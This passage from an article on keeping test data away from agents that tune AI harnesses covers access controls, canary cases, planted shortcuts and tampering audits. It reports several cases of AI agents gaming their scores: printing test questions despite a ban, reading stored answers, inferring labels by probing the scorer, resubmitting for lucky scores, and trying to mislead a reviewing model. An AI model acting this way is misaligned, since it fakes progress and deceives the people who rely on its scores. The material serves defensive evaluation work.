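The search cases can also reveal facts about the test cases when both come from the same source. On CypherBench, where the agent writes queries for databases of linked facts, Lu and colleagues drew both sets from the same 11 databases, and they point out that the result therefore measures performance on familiar databases. For BIRD-SQL, they used different databases for each set. CypherBench had the largest gain from the tuned prompt (11.5 points). It also gained most from a second stage, in which the agent revises each query with the help of solved training examples (4.4 points, compared with 1.2 or 1.3 on the other benchmarks). Knowledge of particular databases could explain this, though the experiment doesn't isolate it. Such knowledge is a real improvement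 for a company that will keep querying the same databases, but the test score is too high for one that wants an agent for new databases.

Hiding the test cases does not protect against an exploit of the judge, such as Wahi's preamble of stock phrases, if the same judge scores both sets.

### When fitting the evaluation set is the job

Nie and colleagues distinguish two uses of automatic optimisation. In one, a model rewrites a single program to improve a metric, such as its speed. In the other, it changes a system built on a language model so that the system behaves as the developer wants on many inputs. The second use requires held-out cases because the developer cares about inputs nobody has seen yet, whereas in the first, the program being scored may be the whole product.

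Suppose a proposer searches for a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. A checker can expand the proposed formulas symbolically and compare each of the four results with the definition of matrix multiplication. If they agree, the method works for every pair of matrices. The check doesn't rely on a sample of cases, so the case error described earlier is zero, and because it is exact, there is no scoring error either. The proposer can safely see the checker, the score and every failed attempt, because the only way to pass is to find a correct method.

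This argument depends on the check being exact. If the checker instead multiplied 100 stored pairs of matrices and compared the answers, a program containing a table of the 100 answers would also pass. The search would then need hidden cases again, even though it still produces an algorithm.

Fitting is also legitimate when the developer wants good performance on one long task. Wang and colleagues, who had found that tuning brought no gain on unseen command-line tasks, tested this on games from ARC-AGI-3. These are interactive puzzles without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares how many actions the agent and a person need.

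Two methods each had a budget of 2,000 actions. In one, the agent kept a fixed harness and used each attempt to improve the next. In the other, the agent could also rewrite its harness as it played, adding notes, skills and tools. Both started from a strong harness designed for such puzzles.

| Benchmark | Model | Fixed harness | Harness revised during the task | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
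| ARC-AGI-3, 25 games | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, 25 games | GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 38.2 | 81% |
| EdgeBench, 5 games | Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.3 | 54.7 | 13% |
| EdgeBench, 5 games | GPT-5.4 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 9% |

The headline gain of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 is relative, amounting to 34 points for one model and 17 for the other. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher with the revised harness in 19 of the 25 games and lower in 4. Much of the gain came from tools the agent wrote for itself, such as one that compares successive screens. When the agent could revise only its notes, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.3.

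On EdgeBench, a benchmark of long tasks that includes games such as NetHack, the agent had 12 hours per game and the average gain was 11%. The starting harnesses were Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had developed extensively for their own models. The revised harness did worse in 3 of the 10 pairings of model and game. The average gain is much less certain than the one on ARC-AGI-3 because it comes from five games and two runs of each.

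Wang and colleagues suggest that harness revision works here because the games are hard, unfamiliar and full of detailed feedback. The experiment doesn't break the rule about test data, because the feedback comes from the game and the agent would have it whenever it played. Wang and colleagues don't claim that a harness built for one game is better at another. A developer who wanted to reuse the revised harness on new games would need to test it on games the agent had not played, because the scores in the table would not be suitable evidence.

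Fitting an agent to a single task doesn't remove scoring errors. An agent that finds a bug in a game's scoring can gain points without playing better, and there is no held-out game on which to detect this.

### Rules about the domain and rules about the cases

The help-desk company wants its prompt to work on new messages, but some specific rules belong in it. Banning all specific numbers and names would remove real company policy along with the memorised cases. Wahi ran into this problem in contract review, where the tuning loop added thresholds that experts recognised as the governing standard.

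Wahi distinguishes rules about the domain, which would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the evaluation set, from rules about the cases, which are correct only because of the particular cases in the set.

Suppose the proposer adds this line to the help-desk prompt: "Send requests for refunds above £200 to account access." It may have taken the rule from a written company policy that requires an identity check for large refunds, which the account access team carries out. Or there may be no such policy, and the proposer may have noticed that the agent sent three requests for large refunds to billing when staff had labelled all three as account access. In that case, staff chose the label because those customers were also locked out of their accounts.

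On the search set, the line fixes three messages and adds three points in both cases. Suppose three in every 100 new messages ask for a large refund. If the policy exists, the line fixes all of them and again adds three points. If it doesn't, and half of these customers happen to be locked out, the old agent is right on half of these messages and the new one is right on the other half, so the average gain is zero.

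A string check receives the same string in both stories, so its verdict will be wrong in one of them. Wahi's system looks for runs of about ten words copied from a training case and for identifiers that appear in only one case, but the refund rule has neither. The filter in HERO would also let the rule through, since the reference answers contain only queue names and the rule adds no new queue name.

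A small validation set may not help either. If 3% of messages ask for large refunds, a random set of 20 has about a 54% chance of containing none, in which case the rule has no effect on the score. Wahi's policy is to keep edits that leave the score unchanged, so the rule would stay.

Wahi leaves the decision to a language model that judges whether each edit will generalise. The reviewer can request a reason, but it reads text that another model wrote to get the edit approved. Of the 13 changes that Wahi's automatic checks stopped or reversed, the reviewer had approved six that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

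Where a rule came from is also only evidence about whether it is right. Staff may follow a sensible practice that nobody wrote down, and a proposer may correctly infer it from three messages. A written policy may be out of date. Wahi's question is about new cases, and the company can answer it by having staff label ten new requests for large refunds. If only half of such requests belonged to account access, the chance that all ten would is about one in a thousand.

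## How are held-out data kept out of the optimiser's reach?

New labelled messages are a reliable test of a rule only if the optimiser has had no access to them. A written prohibition doesn't guarantee that, since VeRO's proposer printed a test question despite one. Developers therefore prevent the process running the proposer from opening the test data, using ordinary tools such as user accounts, file permissions and a program that controls access to the scores. Finding every other route to the data is harder.

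### A design for the help desk

Suppose the company pays staff to label another 100 messages, so that it has 200. Before any tuning, it assigns 60 to the search set, 40 to the validation set and 100 to the test set, and it never changes that split. If it drew a new split halfway through, messages the proposer had already seen would end up in the test set.

The company puts all of a customer's messages in the same set, so that related messages stay together. Suppose half the messages come in pairs, where one customer wrote twice about the same fault. If the company shuffled the messages individually, about 15 of the 100 test messages would have their partner in the search set. The first version of the agent gets 30% of messages wrong, so a proposer that memorised the partners' answers could gain up to 4.5 points on the test set without helping any new customer. Where possible, the newest messages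 should go into the test set, because the agent will also work on messages that arrive after tuning.

Next, the company stores the test messages, the validation and test labels, and the scoring code under a user account whose files the proposer's process cannot read. The proposer gets the search messages with their labels, the routing policy, and the required output format.

Evaluation needs the same care because it runs code that the proposer wrote. If the harness runs under the evaluator's account, it can open the label file even though the proposer can't. The evaluator should start the target agent under a third account, in a folder that contains only the message, and score the output after the agent has exited. It should also delete anything the harness saved during a validation or test run. Otherwise, a harness with a memory feature could write the messages to a file that the proposer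 reads in the next round.

The proposer requests evaluations through a gate, a small program that runs them and returns only what the company permits. For the search set, it returns every result with its trace. For the validation set, it returns the aggregate score or just whether the version beat the best so far, and it could use the Ladder or Thresholdout to reveal less. For the test set, it returns nothing during tuning. The gate must always run the whole validation set, because a proposer that could choose the messages could get their scores one at a time.

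The gate also logs each request and stops answering after a fixed number. If the proposer submits the same version twice, the gate should return the stored score, because rerunning it would let the proposer raise its score by chance. If an agent's score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs would be about three points above the average, even though the agent hadn't changed.

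The company then looks for other copies of the labels. Wahi's agents found labels in old result files, and the coding agents on SWE-bench Pro found the fixes in the version history and on the internet. Deleting a label file from the latest version of a project leaves it in the history, so the company should start a new repository. It should also block all network connections except the one to the model provider. The help desk's customer records are a less obvious source, since they may show the queue where staff eventually put each ticket. The agent therefore needs a snapshot of the records from before each message arrived.

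When tuning ends, the company chooses a version by its validation score, then scores that version and the original harness once on the same test messages. If it resumes tuning after reading the result, the test set has influenced a choice, so staff label a new one. The old test messages can join the search set.

### VeRO's five components

VeRO, by Ursekar and colleagues, implements much of this design for proposers that are coding agents. It has five components, each aimed at a different kind of violation.

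| Component | How it works | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Git Worktree | Gives the proposer its own working copy of the agent's code and saves every change as a version | Unrecorded changes |
| Dataset | Shows cases through a viewer that covers only the permitted sets | Reading the test data |
| Filesystem | Applies rules about which files the proposer may open or change | Editing the tests or evaluation code |
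| Experiment Database | Stores scores, errors and traces, and shows them through a viewer | Access to results that leaves no record |
| Evaluator | Runs the requested version and deducts the run from a budget | Running more evaluations than the limit |

In the experiment without these blocks, the Dataset component would have stopped the proposer from printing test questions. With the Evaluator, it would not have mattered whether nine versions fitted within a limit of eight, because the budget would have run out. VeRO also prevents the proposer from raising the score by switching the target agent to a stronger model.

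VeRO applies its rules to the tools that the proposer uses. This works only if every route to the data passes through one of those tools. A command line offers many ways to open a file, so a developer who gives the proposer a command line should also set permissions in the operating system. A Git worktree shares its history with the original repository, so the proposer could still read any labels once committed there.

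### Separate roles in PROCTOR

Wahi blames most of the observed failures on single components that held too many powers, such as an agent that could read its environment and was also scored on its answers. Wahi's system, PROCTOR, divides the work among four roles:

- The Orchestrator runs evaluations, splits the cases and applies edits. It is the only role with tools and a lasting memory.
- The Critic reads failed search cases and explains what went wrong, but may not write any prompt text.
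- The Optimizer, called the writer here to avoid confusion, drafts a small edit from that explanation.
- The Teacher grades the draft by reading it.

The Critic, the writer and the Teacher receive text from the Orchestrator and return text. They cannot open files, and they start each round with no memory of earlier ones.

An edit $e$ to the harness $H$ survives only if

$$M(e) = 1, \qquad T(e) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(H + e) \ge R(H),$$

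where $M$ is the result of a set of mechanical checks, $T$ is the Teacher's verdict and $R$ is the pass rate on the search set. The mechanical checks come first, and the Teacher cannot overrule them. They reject an edit that changes more than two instructions, adds more than one example, tells the agent to open files or run commands, or breaks the prompt's format. The limit on instructions rises to five when the Critic finds that existing rules contradict each other. This order also saves money, because the mechanical checks cost almost nothing, the Teacher's review takes about 10,000 tokens and a new evaluation takes about 10 million.

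PROCTOR makes one fixed split of the cases, with the same share of passes and failures in both parts. The other roles never see a test case, and even the Orchestrator sees only the overall test pass rate.

Wahi logs 13 rejections and reversals. Six were of edits that lowered the pass rate despite the Teacher's approval, three were of edits that told the agent to read files or run commands, and two were of edits that added too many examples. The other two match incidents from before the safeguards were complete. In one, a proposer replaced the rubric with a placeholder, and in the other, agents passed an impossible case by reading stored answers. A human audit caught the placeholder, so the log seems to mix automatic catches with earlier failures. It also doesn't count the bad edits that got through, so it can't be used to work out what share the checks catch.

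Wahi considers only the 100-case run, which held out 19 cases, large enough to support a claim about new cases. In that run, the Teacher accepted the first draft and no safeguard intervened. The gains on the search and test cases were nearly equal, which is modest evidence that an ordinary edit can also help on new cases, but the run gives no evidence of how well the safeguards work.

Most of Wahi's evaluation sets had no test cases, because PROCTOR's published rules set none aside when there are fewer than 20 cases, as in seven of the ten sets. For larger sets, the rules limit the test part to eight cases, although the 100-case run evidently departed from this. If an agent gets 70% of new messages right, its measured accuracy on eight of them has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

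### Anthropic's automated researchers

In two 2026 experiments, Anthropic tested this kind of separation on more capable optimisers. Teams of Claude agents invented methods for training small models, and a separate evaluator scored the results. The agents changed training methods instead of a harness, but like a proposer, they submitted versions and used the scores to write the next ones.

In the first experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The researchers removed all the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. The agents could send predictions to a remote program for scoring as often as they liked. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct labels. The agents reached 0.97 on chat data, while two of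 the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods.

The agents also found ways to raise the score that none of the researchers had predicted:

- They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- They changed the prediction for one test item, checked whether the score rose or fell, and so learned its label. They did this for the five items they were least sure about.
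- They noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, so they could predict the labels without using the weak model.
- They ran the code samples they were supposed to judge, which revealed the labels directly.

Limiting the number of submissions helped only at extreme settings, such as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. The precision of the reported score also matters, because an agent can infer a label from one changed prediction only if the score is precise enough to show the change. Rounding the score would hide most of these changes. It would help less against choosing lucky seeds, and would not stop agents from exploiting patterns in the data.

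Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set. They then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding data, and one worked on both while the other failed on coding. A method they tried on a production model gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The second experiment, from August, had a stricter separation. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce faults in a small model one at a time, such as its tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Each agent submitted the trained model itself, so it had no list of predictions to change one by one. The held-out data belonged to a user account that only the evaluator could read. The agents knew which benchmarks counted towards the score but saw none of the items, and an additional benchmark was hidden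 from them entirely. Before a method could run, a separate model checked its code for benchmark data and other forbidden shortcuts, and any later change needed a new approval.

The evaluator returned an overall score, a score for each known benchmark and a pass or fail on general ability. For benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

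The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. If a method scores 0.6 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, its ordinary average is 0.4 but its geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't succeed by exploiting one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

A monitor that read the agents' records afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In 10, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewing model, with some cases in more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky resubmission. The true number may be higher, because the count includes only what the monitor detected. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A gate that returns the stored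 score for an unchanged method removes the incentive to resubmit it.

The evaluation also had weaknesses unrelated to cheating. The researchers used the hidden benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for further tests, which made it a validation set for those tests. They acknowledge this and treat a separate audit with simulated conversations as the real test. The check on general ability used only 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, so a method could lose roughly 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten final models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

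Hiding the items did not prevent the agents from overfitting to a benchmark's features either. In a supplementary experiment, they tuned against a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant*, a commentary on the study, reports figures from its appendix. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but its results on two others were −11.9% and 2.0%.

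### Limiting memorisation on the search set

Access controls protect the validation and test sets, but the proposer still reads the whole search set. A proposer that only memorises that set wastes the tuning budget, so some systems also limit what its edits may contain.

PROCTOR's limits on edits and examples serve this purpose, and it also sets rules for what each example contains. An example must replace names, dates and identifiers with placeholders, reconstruct the pattern of a case without quoting it, state the principle involved, and show a wrong and a right action. For the message about a double charge and a failed login, a suitable example would describe a customer locked out by a payment problem, state that the cause of a problem decides the queue, and show account access as the wrong choice and billing as the right one. If the writer can't state a principle, the example probably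 teaches only one case.

A limit per round slows memorisation but doesn't stop it. The first version of the help-desk agent gets about 18 of the 60 search messages wrong, so at one example per round, the proposer could store all 18 in 18 rounds. The company also needs a limit on the harness's total size.

A more systematic version comes from Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, whose method appeared earlier among the competitors of TransHarness. They borrow the idea of regularisation from model training, where it means discouraging complexity so that a model fits the general pattern and not the quirks of its training data. RRSI first limits the number of separate edits in a proposal. In round $t$ of $T$, the limit is

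$$b_t = b_{\min} + \frac{b_{\max} - b_{\min}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

rounded to a whole number. With limits of 4 and 1, a proposal may combine four edits at the start, two or three halfway through and one at the end. Later results are then easier to attribute to a particular change. The proposer also sees a record of every earlier attempt, including the failures, so it doesn't keep testing the same idea on the same cases. If progress stalls, RRSI reserves part of the limit for parts of the harness that the proposer has not yet changed.

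RRSI also makes it harder for a version to replace the current one. A language model reads each edit before the evaluation and rejects any that contains task names, answers or other details of the benchmark, so a leaking edit never gets an inflated score. RRSI then compares the new score with the best so far, $S^*$, and rejects the version if

$$\hat S(H') < S^* - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the amount by which scores vary when the starting harness runs repeatedly without changes. This prevents a series of small losses, each within the noise, from adding up to a large one. If a version's gain over the current harness exceeds $\delta$, RRSI also limits how much more it may cost to run, with a higher limit for larger gains. Parts of the harness that bring no gain for several rounds become candidates for deletion.

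Xia and colleagues tuned a harness on 120 legal tasks, then tested it on 40 others from the same benchmark and on three other benchmarks of office work. They also removed each group of limits in turn.

| Version | Search tasks | New tasks, same benchmark | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Tuned without limits | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
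| Limits on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Limits on acceptance only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| All limits (RRSI) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Tuning without limits gave the largest gain on the search tasks (3.4 points) and the smallest on the other benchmarks (0.6). With all the limits, the gains were 1.1 and 3.9 points. On the ordinary test set of 40 tasks, the four tuned versions scored within half a point of each other. For a developer who had only that test set, the only reason to prefer RRSI would have been that it cost less to run.

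Language models graded at least part of this office work, so some of the gain could come from writing that appeals to those models. Xia and colleagues also tested RRSI on engineering design, where simulators do the grading, and found gains of 4.9 points on the search benchmark and 4.3 on a different one. But strict limits can block all progress, as in the TransHarness comparison, where RRSI accepted no new version.

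Another approach adapts dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a model so that it doesn't depend on any particular combination of them. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, describes a method called SkillEvoReg that hides random parts of a skill file while the agent attempts a task. The proposer then revises the file using the record of that attempt.

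### What the separation costs

Test cases are expensive, and a small set of them measures gains imprecisely. Suppose a new version of the help-desk agent corrects 15% of messages and breaks 5%, a true gain of ten points. If the company scores both versions on the same $n$ messages, the standard error of the measured gain is $\sqrt{0.19/n}$, which is about 10 points for 20 messages and 4.4 points for 100. The company needs at least 76 test messages for a ten-point gain to be twice its standard error, and it has to pay for as many again whenever it replaces the test set.

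Removing an agent's tools can also break it, and Wahi's agents got stuck in loops. Wahi fixed two of the four affected cases by adding a note, below the instruction to read a reference file, that told the agent not to use missing tools. The other two worked only after Wahi moved the note above that instruction and stated that it took priority.

Hidden checks make failures harder to diagnose. PROCTOR's instructions to the writer allowed up to four edits and three examples per round, but the mechanical checks rejected anything over two edits and one example. A writer could therefore follow its instructions and still fail, and Wahi suggests that this happened in both rejections for too many examples. A text check catches such mistakes using few tokens, but a hidden formatting error that surfaces only during an evaluation wastes nearly all the tokens used in a round. In the 100-case run, diagnosing,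 writing and grading the edit used about 15,000 tokens, while the evaluations used about 45 million. It is therefore worth checking the output format before the evaluation and telling the proposer exactly what is wrong with it, which reveals nothing about the answers.

Explanations from an LLM grader are riskier. When the Teacher rejects a draft, PROCTOR sends the Teacher's reasons to the writer, which gets up to three attempts and remembers the earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that a draft accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only suit the Teacher better. If the Teacher accepts a bad edit 20% of the time, three independent attempts would raise the chance of acceptance to 49%, and the feedback could raise it further. The evaluation that follows may miss the mistake, because an edit that memorises search cases raises the search score. The company could give reasons only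 for mechanical rejections and drop any draft the Teacher rejects, but it would lose some good edits that needed a second attempt.

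## How can leakage be detected once tuning is done?

Access controls can fail unnoticed, as Wahi's did when old result files stayed in the agents' working folders. The help-desk company therefore needs to check a finished harness for leaks before customers depend on it. The available checks detect different signs of leakage, and a harness can pass several while still relying on leaked answers.

### Cases that no honest agent can pass

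A labelling mistake exposed Wahi's leak. One of the 47 contract cases required the agent to report the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, so an agent that doesn't use the stored answers can pass at most 46 cases. The agents that had found the stored answers passed all 47.

Wahi now plants such cases and calls them canary cases, after the decoy passwords that security teams use to detect intruders. A score of 100% triggers a search for leaked labels before the system accepts the result or promotes the version.

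Canaries are most useful in small sets, where an agent can get a perfect score without cheating. In one of Wahi's sets, an agent without access to the answers passed eight of nine cases. If it passes each case with that probability, it will pass all nine about 35% of the time. On the 47 contract cases, where the pass rate without access to the answers was 68.1%, the chance of a perfect score is about one in 70 million. But a developer has to know that pass rate to tell that a perfect score is suspicious, and canaries don't require it.

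The developer should check the canary directly instead of waiting for a perfect score. Version B of the help-desk agent, which copied the label on half the messages, scored 85%, so an alarm set at 100% would have missed it. One canary would catch it half the time, and three would catch it 87.5% of the time. The canary could be a plain billing question labelled with a queue that doesn't exist, which an agent choosing among four real queues can't guess. If the proposer sees the labels in the search set, the canary must stay out of that set, because the proposer might write a rule to "fix" it. Wahi notes that an exploit could be designed to fail the canary, though this has not come up in practice.

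### Planted shortcuts

A developer can also plant a shortcut and record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general method. The agent acts on its task through a wrapper, a layer of software that handles every action. The designer plants shortcuts in the wrapper and writes a rule $h(o,a)$ for each one, which returns 1 if action $a$ in situation $o$ uses the shortcut and 0 otherwise. A program can then count the uses without anyone having to interpret the agent's behaviour.

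They tried this on text games wrapped in a mock file system. In some games, a hidden file contains the solution, and opening it triggers the rule. In others, the visible game code has a planted bug. One version of Tower of Hanoi accepts a larger disk on top of a smaller one, and a version of Wordle accepts words that are too short and fills in the correct letters.

The company could test its finished harness in the same way, by putting a decoy spreadsheet of labels where the agent can find it and logging every access. If the decoy's labels are wrong, the agent's answers also show whether it copied them or only looked. An agent that opens the file on 1% of messages has about a 63% chance of opening it at least once in 100 messages. Running the original harness in the same folder shows whether tuning introduced the behaviour.

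Planting shortcuts to catch cheating detects only the use of those shortcuts, so the cheating rates that Roth and colleagues measured on terminal tasks are lower bounds. File traps are easy to copy between tasks, but a designer has to write each planted bug by hand. A triggered detection rule also doesn't prove that an agent intended to cheat, because the agent may have opened the file while exploring.

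### Search scores that rise alone

Wahi's overfitting warning compares the search score $R_{\rm tr}$ and the held-out score $R_{\rm te}$ in round $k$ with those of the previous round. It appears when

$$R_{\rm tr}^{(k)} > R_{\rm tr}^{(k-1)} \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\rm te}^{(k)} \le R_{\rm te}^{(k-1)}.$$

Wahi's held-out sets mostly had four to eight cases, so one case moved the score by 12 to 25 points. In the earlier example, an edit corrects 15% of help-desk messages and breaks 5%, a real gain of ten points. With eight held-out messages, the held-out score would fail to rise about 42% of the time, and the system would give a false warning.

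A stricter test counts only the cases whose result changed between the two versions. If the edit made no real difference, each change is equally likely to be a fix or a new failure. Six changes would then all go the same way with a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3%. For five changes the probability is 6%, just above the usual 5% limit. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that the smallest detectable gain on 60 tasks is therefore six tasks, or ten points. On eight cases it is 75 points, and on four cases no result can pass the test.

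Ten points on 60 cases is also the best case, because it assumes that the edit breaks nothing. In the example, where it breaks 5% of messages, the same test would detect the gain only about 30% of the time. To estimate the number of cases needed, let $p_d$ be the share of cases whose result changes and $\Delta$ the true gain. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the company needs approximately

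$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_d} + 0.84\sqrt{p_d - \Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

held-out cases. With $p_d = 0.20$ and $\Delta = 0.10$, this gives about 155. The 76 messages calculated earlier make the gain twice its standard error, but they would detect it only about half the time. The 100 test messages in the company's design would detect it about 60% of the time.

These figures assume that both versions run on the same messages. If each version ran on different messages, the company would need about 290 per version. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar median saving, a factor of 2.15, across 40 pairs of models.

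An agent's score also varies between runs on the same cases. In one of Jarmak's comparisons, a lead of 0.054 shrank to 0.0035 after three runs per configuration, and the task that had contributed most of the lead showed no difference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point improvement with 80% probability can take nine runs of each agent. Extra runs reduce this noise but do not make a small set of cases more representative.

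Even a reliable gap between the evaluation-set and held-out scores doesn't prove a leak, because choosing the best of many versions also produces a gap. A leak that also reaches the held-out set produces no gap.

### Copied text in the harness

Wahi's automated checks compare the harness with the search cases for shared ten-word runs and for identifiers that appear in only one case, such as names or reference numbers. A match suggests memorisation. The company should also run these checks against the validation and test messages, because a match with a test message suggests that the proposer saw data it should never have had.

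Some matches are innocent, because a standard disclaimer may appear both in many messages and in company policy. The check also misses a lot of copying at a help desk, where a message shorter than ten words could sit in the prompt in full without triggering the rule. "I was charged twice and now I can't log in" is exactly ten words long. The check also misses paraphrases and tables that store a numerical code for each message instead of its text. To catch these, somebody has to read the harness and work out what it does.

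### Reading the record with a model

A language model can read far more of a tuning run than a person has time for. To audit VeRO's unrestricted experiment, Ursekar and colleagues added six worked examples to the judge model's list of rules. The examples show that a script may load the test answers to calculate a score but may not print individual results. The researchers do not report how often the judge missed a violation or wrongly flagged a message.

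*Evo-Bench* (2026) uses a model to audit the complete records of the proposer and the target agent, because pattern matching alone could not reliably detect attempts to get round its limits on retrieving information. Reading records also exposed a false success in *Harmony Harness* (2026). A tuned harness appeared to write working, secure code on all 30 search tasks, where the original harness had a combined score of 46.7, but the code was not secure.

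Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, measured models' error rates on the related task of finding tampering in edits to a harness. Their definition of tampering covers changes that corrupt how a system runs, scores, selects or records versions, such as overwriting a calculated accuracy with 1.0. They took recorded edits from three tuning systems and had a model insert pairs of new edits among them. One edit in each pair was tampering, and the other was a legitimate edit that did a similar job in the same place. The auditing models had to find the tampering among all the other changes.

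| Auditor | Tampered edits found (%) | Honest edits flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4 | 81.2 |

Even the best of these rates produces many false alarms when tampering is rare. If two edits out of 100 are tampered, GPT-5.6 Sol would catch 1.7 of them on average and flag about nine honest ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms than the honest edits in the experiment, which closely imitated tampering. A simple classifier that relied on the words in an edit was right 56% of the time, barely better than guessing, so searching for suspicious words would not replace an auditor that understands code.

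The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Luna audit published runs of five systems. It flagged something in 18% to 85% of the rounds, depending on the system. These findings come from one model and are unconfirmed, and many concern poor record-keeping rather than inflated scores. In the two systems with the longest runs, some edits flagged in the first ten rounds were still part of the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds, so an audit of only the last few edits would miss them.

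An audit can also run during tuning. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has a separate agent inspect each program that passes evaluation, and does not build later programs on flagged ones.

### Rewording or replacing the cases

If the company rewords its messages without changing their meaning, a look-up table that matches exact wording will fail and the score will fall. Staff should check the new versions, because a careless rewording can change the correct queue. A harness that stores memorised messages as examples may still recognise the reworded ones, so an unchanged score does not rule out memorisation. Newly labelled messages are a better test for memorisation, but they can share a misleading pattern with the old ones.

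Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, look for such patterns by keeping the questions and answers but changing how the benchmark presents them. Let $R$ be a harness's score in the original format and $R'$ its score in the changed format. The part of the tuned harness's gain that disappears is

$$\big(R(H) - R(H_0)\big) - \big(R'(H) - R'(H_0)\big).$$

The formula compares gains because changing the format can also affect the original harness $H_0$. Removing the known shortcuts from a synthetic benchmark lowered the original harness's score from 81.9% to 15.2%. A harness tuned with HarnessEvolve outscored the original by 11.7 points with the shortcuts and by 3.0 without them. This 8.7-point drop in gain, measured on 208 tasks, has a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 14.9.

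The evidence from real software tasks is weaker. On SWE-bench Pro, changing the layout of the bug reports and the order of fields in tool outputs reduced the gain from 8.57 to 3.81 points. With five attempts at each of 21 tasks, the gain fell from nine extra successes to four, which could be due to chance.

At the help desk, the company could delete the subject lines, where staff may have copied the queue's name. If the original harness drops from 70% to 69% and the tuned one from 90% to 73%, the gain falls from 20 points to 4, so most of it depended on the subject lines. Relying on them is a fault only if new messages won't have the same subject lines. The test also depends on somebody thinking of the right change. Zhu and colleagues use a second model to search for changes that reduce the gain, and programs to check that the task stays the same, but that search can also miss patterns.

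### Removing a suspected shortcut

Once a check flags a suspicious rule or table, the company can delete it and score the harness again. The change in score shows how much the score depends on the deleted part, subject to the same sample-size limits as any other comparison. Harness-Delta Attribution uses this step to estimate overfitting.

A small drop in score after deleting a suspected shortcut doesn't always rule out leakage, because another shortcut may supply the same answers. Suppose the harness stores the answers to ten difficult messages both in a table and as examples in the prompt. Deleting either one leaves the score at 80%, and deleting both returns it to 70%. A large drop can also mislead, since other parts of the harness may depend on the deleted text for legitimate reasons. Scoring the harness with and without that text on new messages helps to distinguish leakage from legitimate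 use, because stored answers don't raise the score there.

### Scoring errors and unknown exploits

These checks can't detect a scoring function that is wrong in the same way on every case. One of Wahi's contracts had an illegal 36-month initial term and a stray semicolon. The agent reported the illegal term, and the judge failed it for not reporting the semicolon. If a judge did this on every contract, tuning would teach the agent to look for punctuation errors, and its score would rise on search, held-out and reworded cases. The canary check would find nothing, and the harness would contain no copied text.

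To find such an error, people have to score some outputs without relying on the judge. If staff reviewed 100 randomly chosen outputs and agreed with the judge on all of them, the company could be 95% confident that staff and the judge would disagree on less than about 3% of all outputs. But the judge could still often be wrong on one rare kind of case.

An exploit that nobody has described is even harder to rule out. Planted shortcuts, text searches and lists of forbidden actions all depend on somebody anticipating the method. A canary depends on this less, because it can detect a stored answer in the agent's output however the agent obtained it. But it misses exploits that don't reproduce a stored answer, such as Wahi's preamble of stock phrases.
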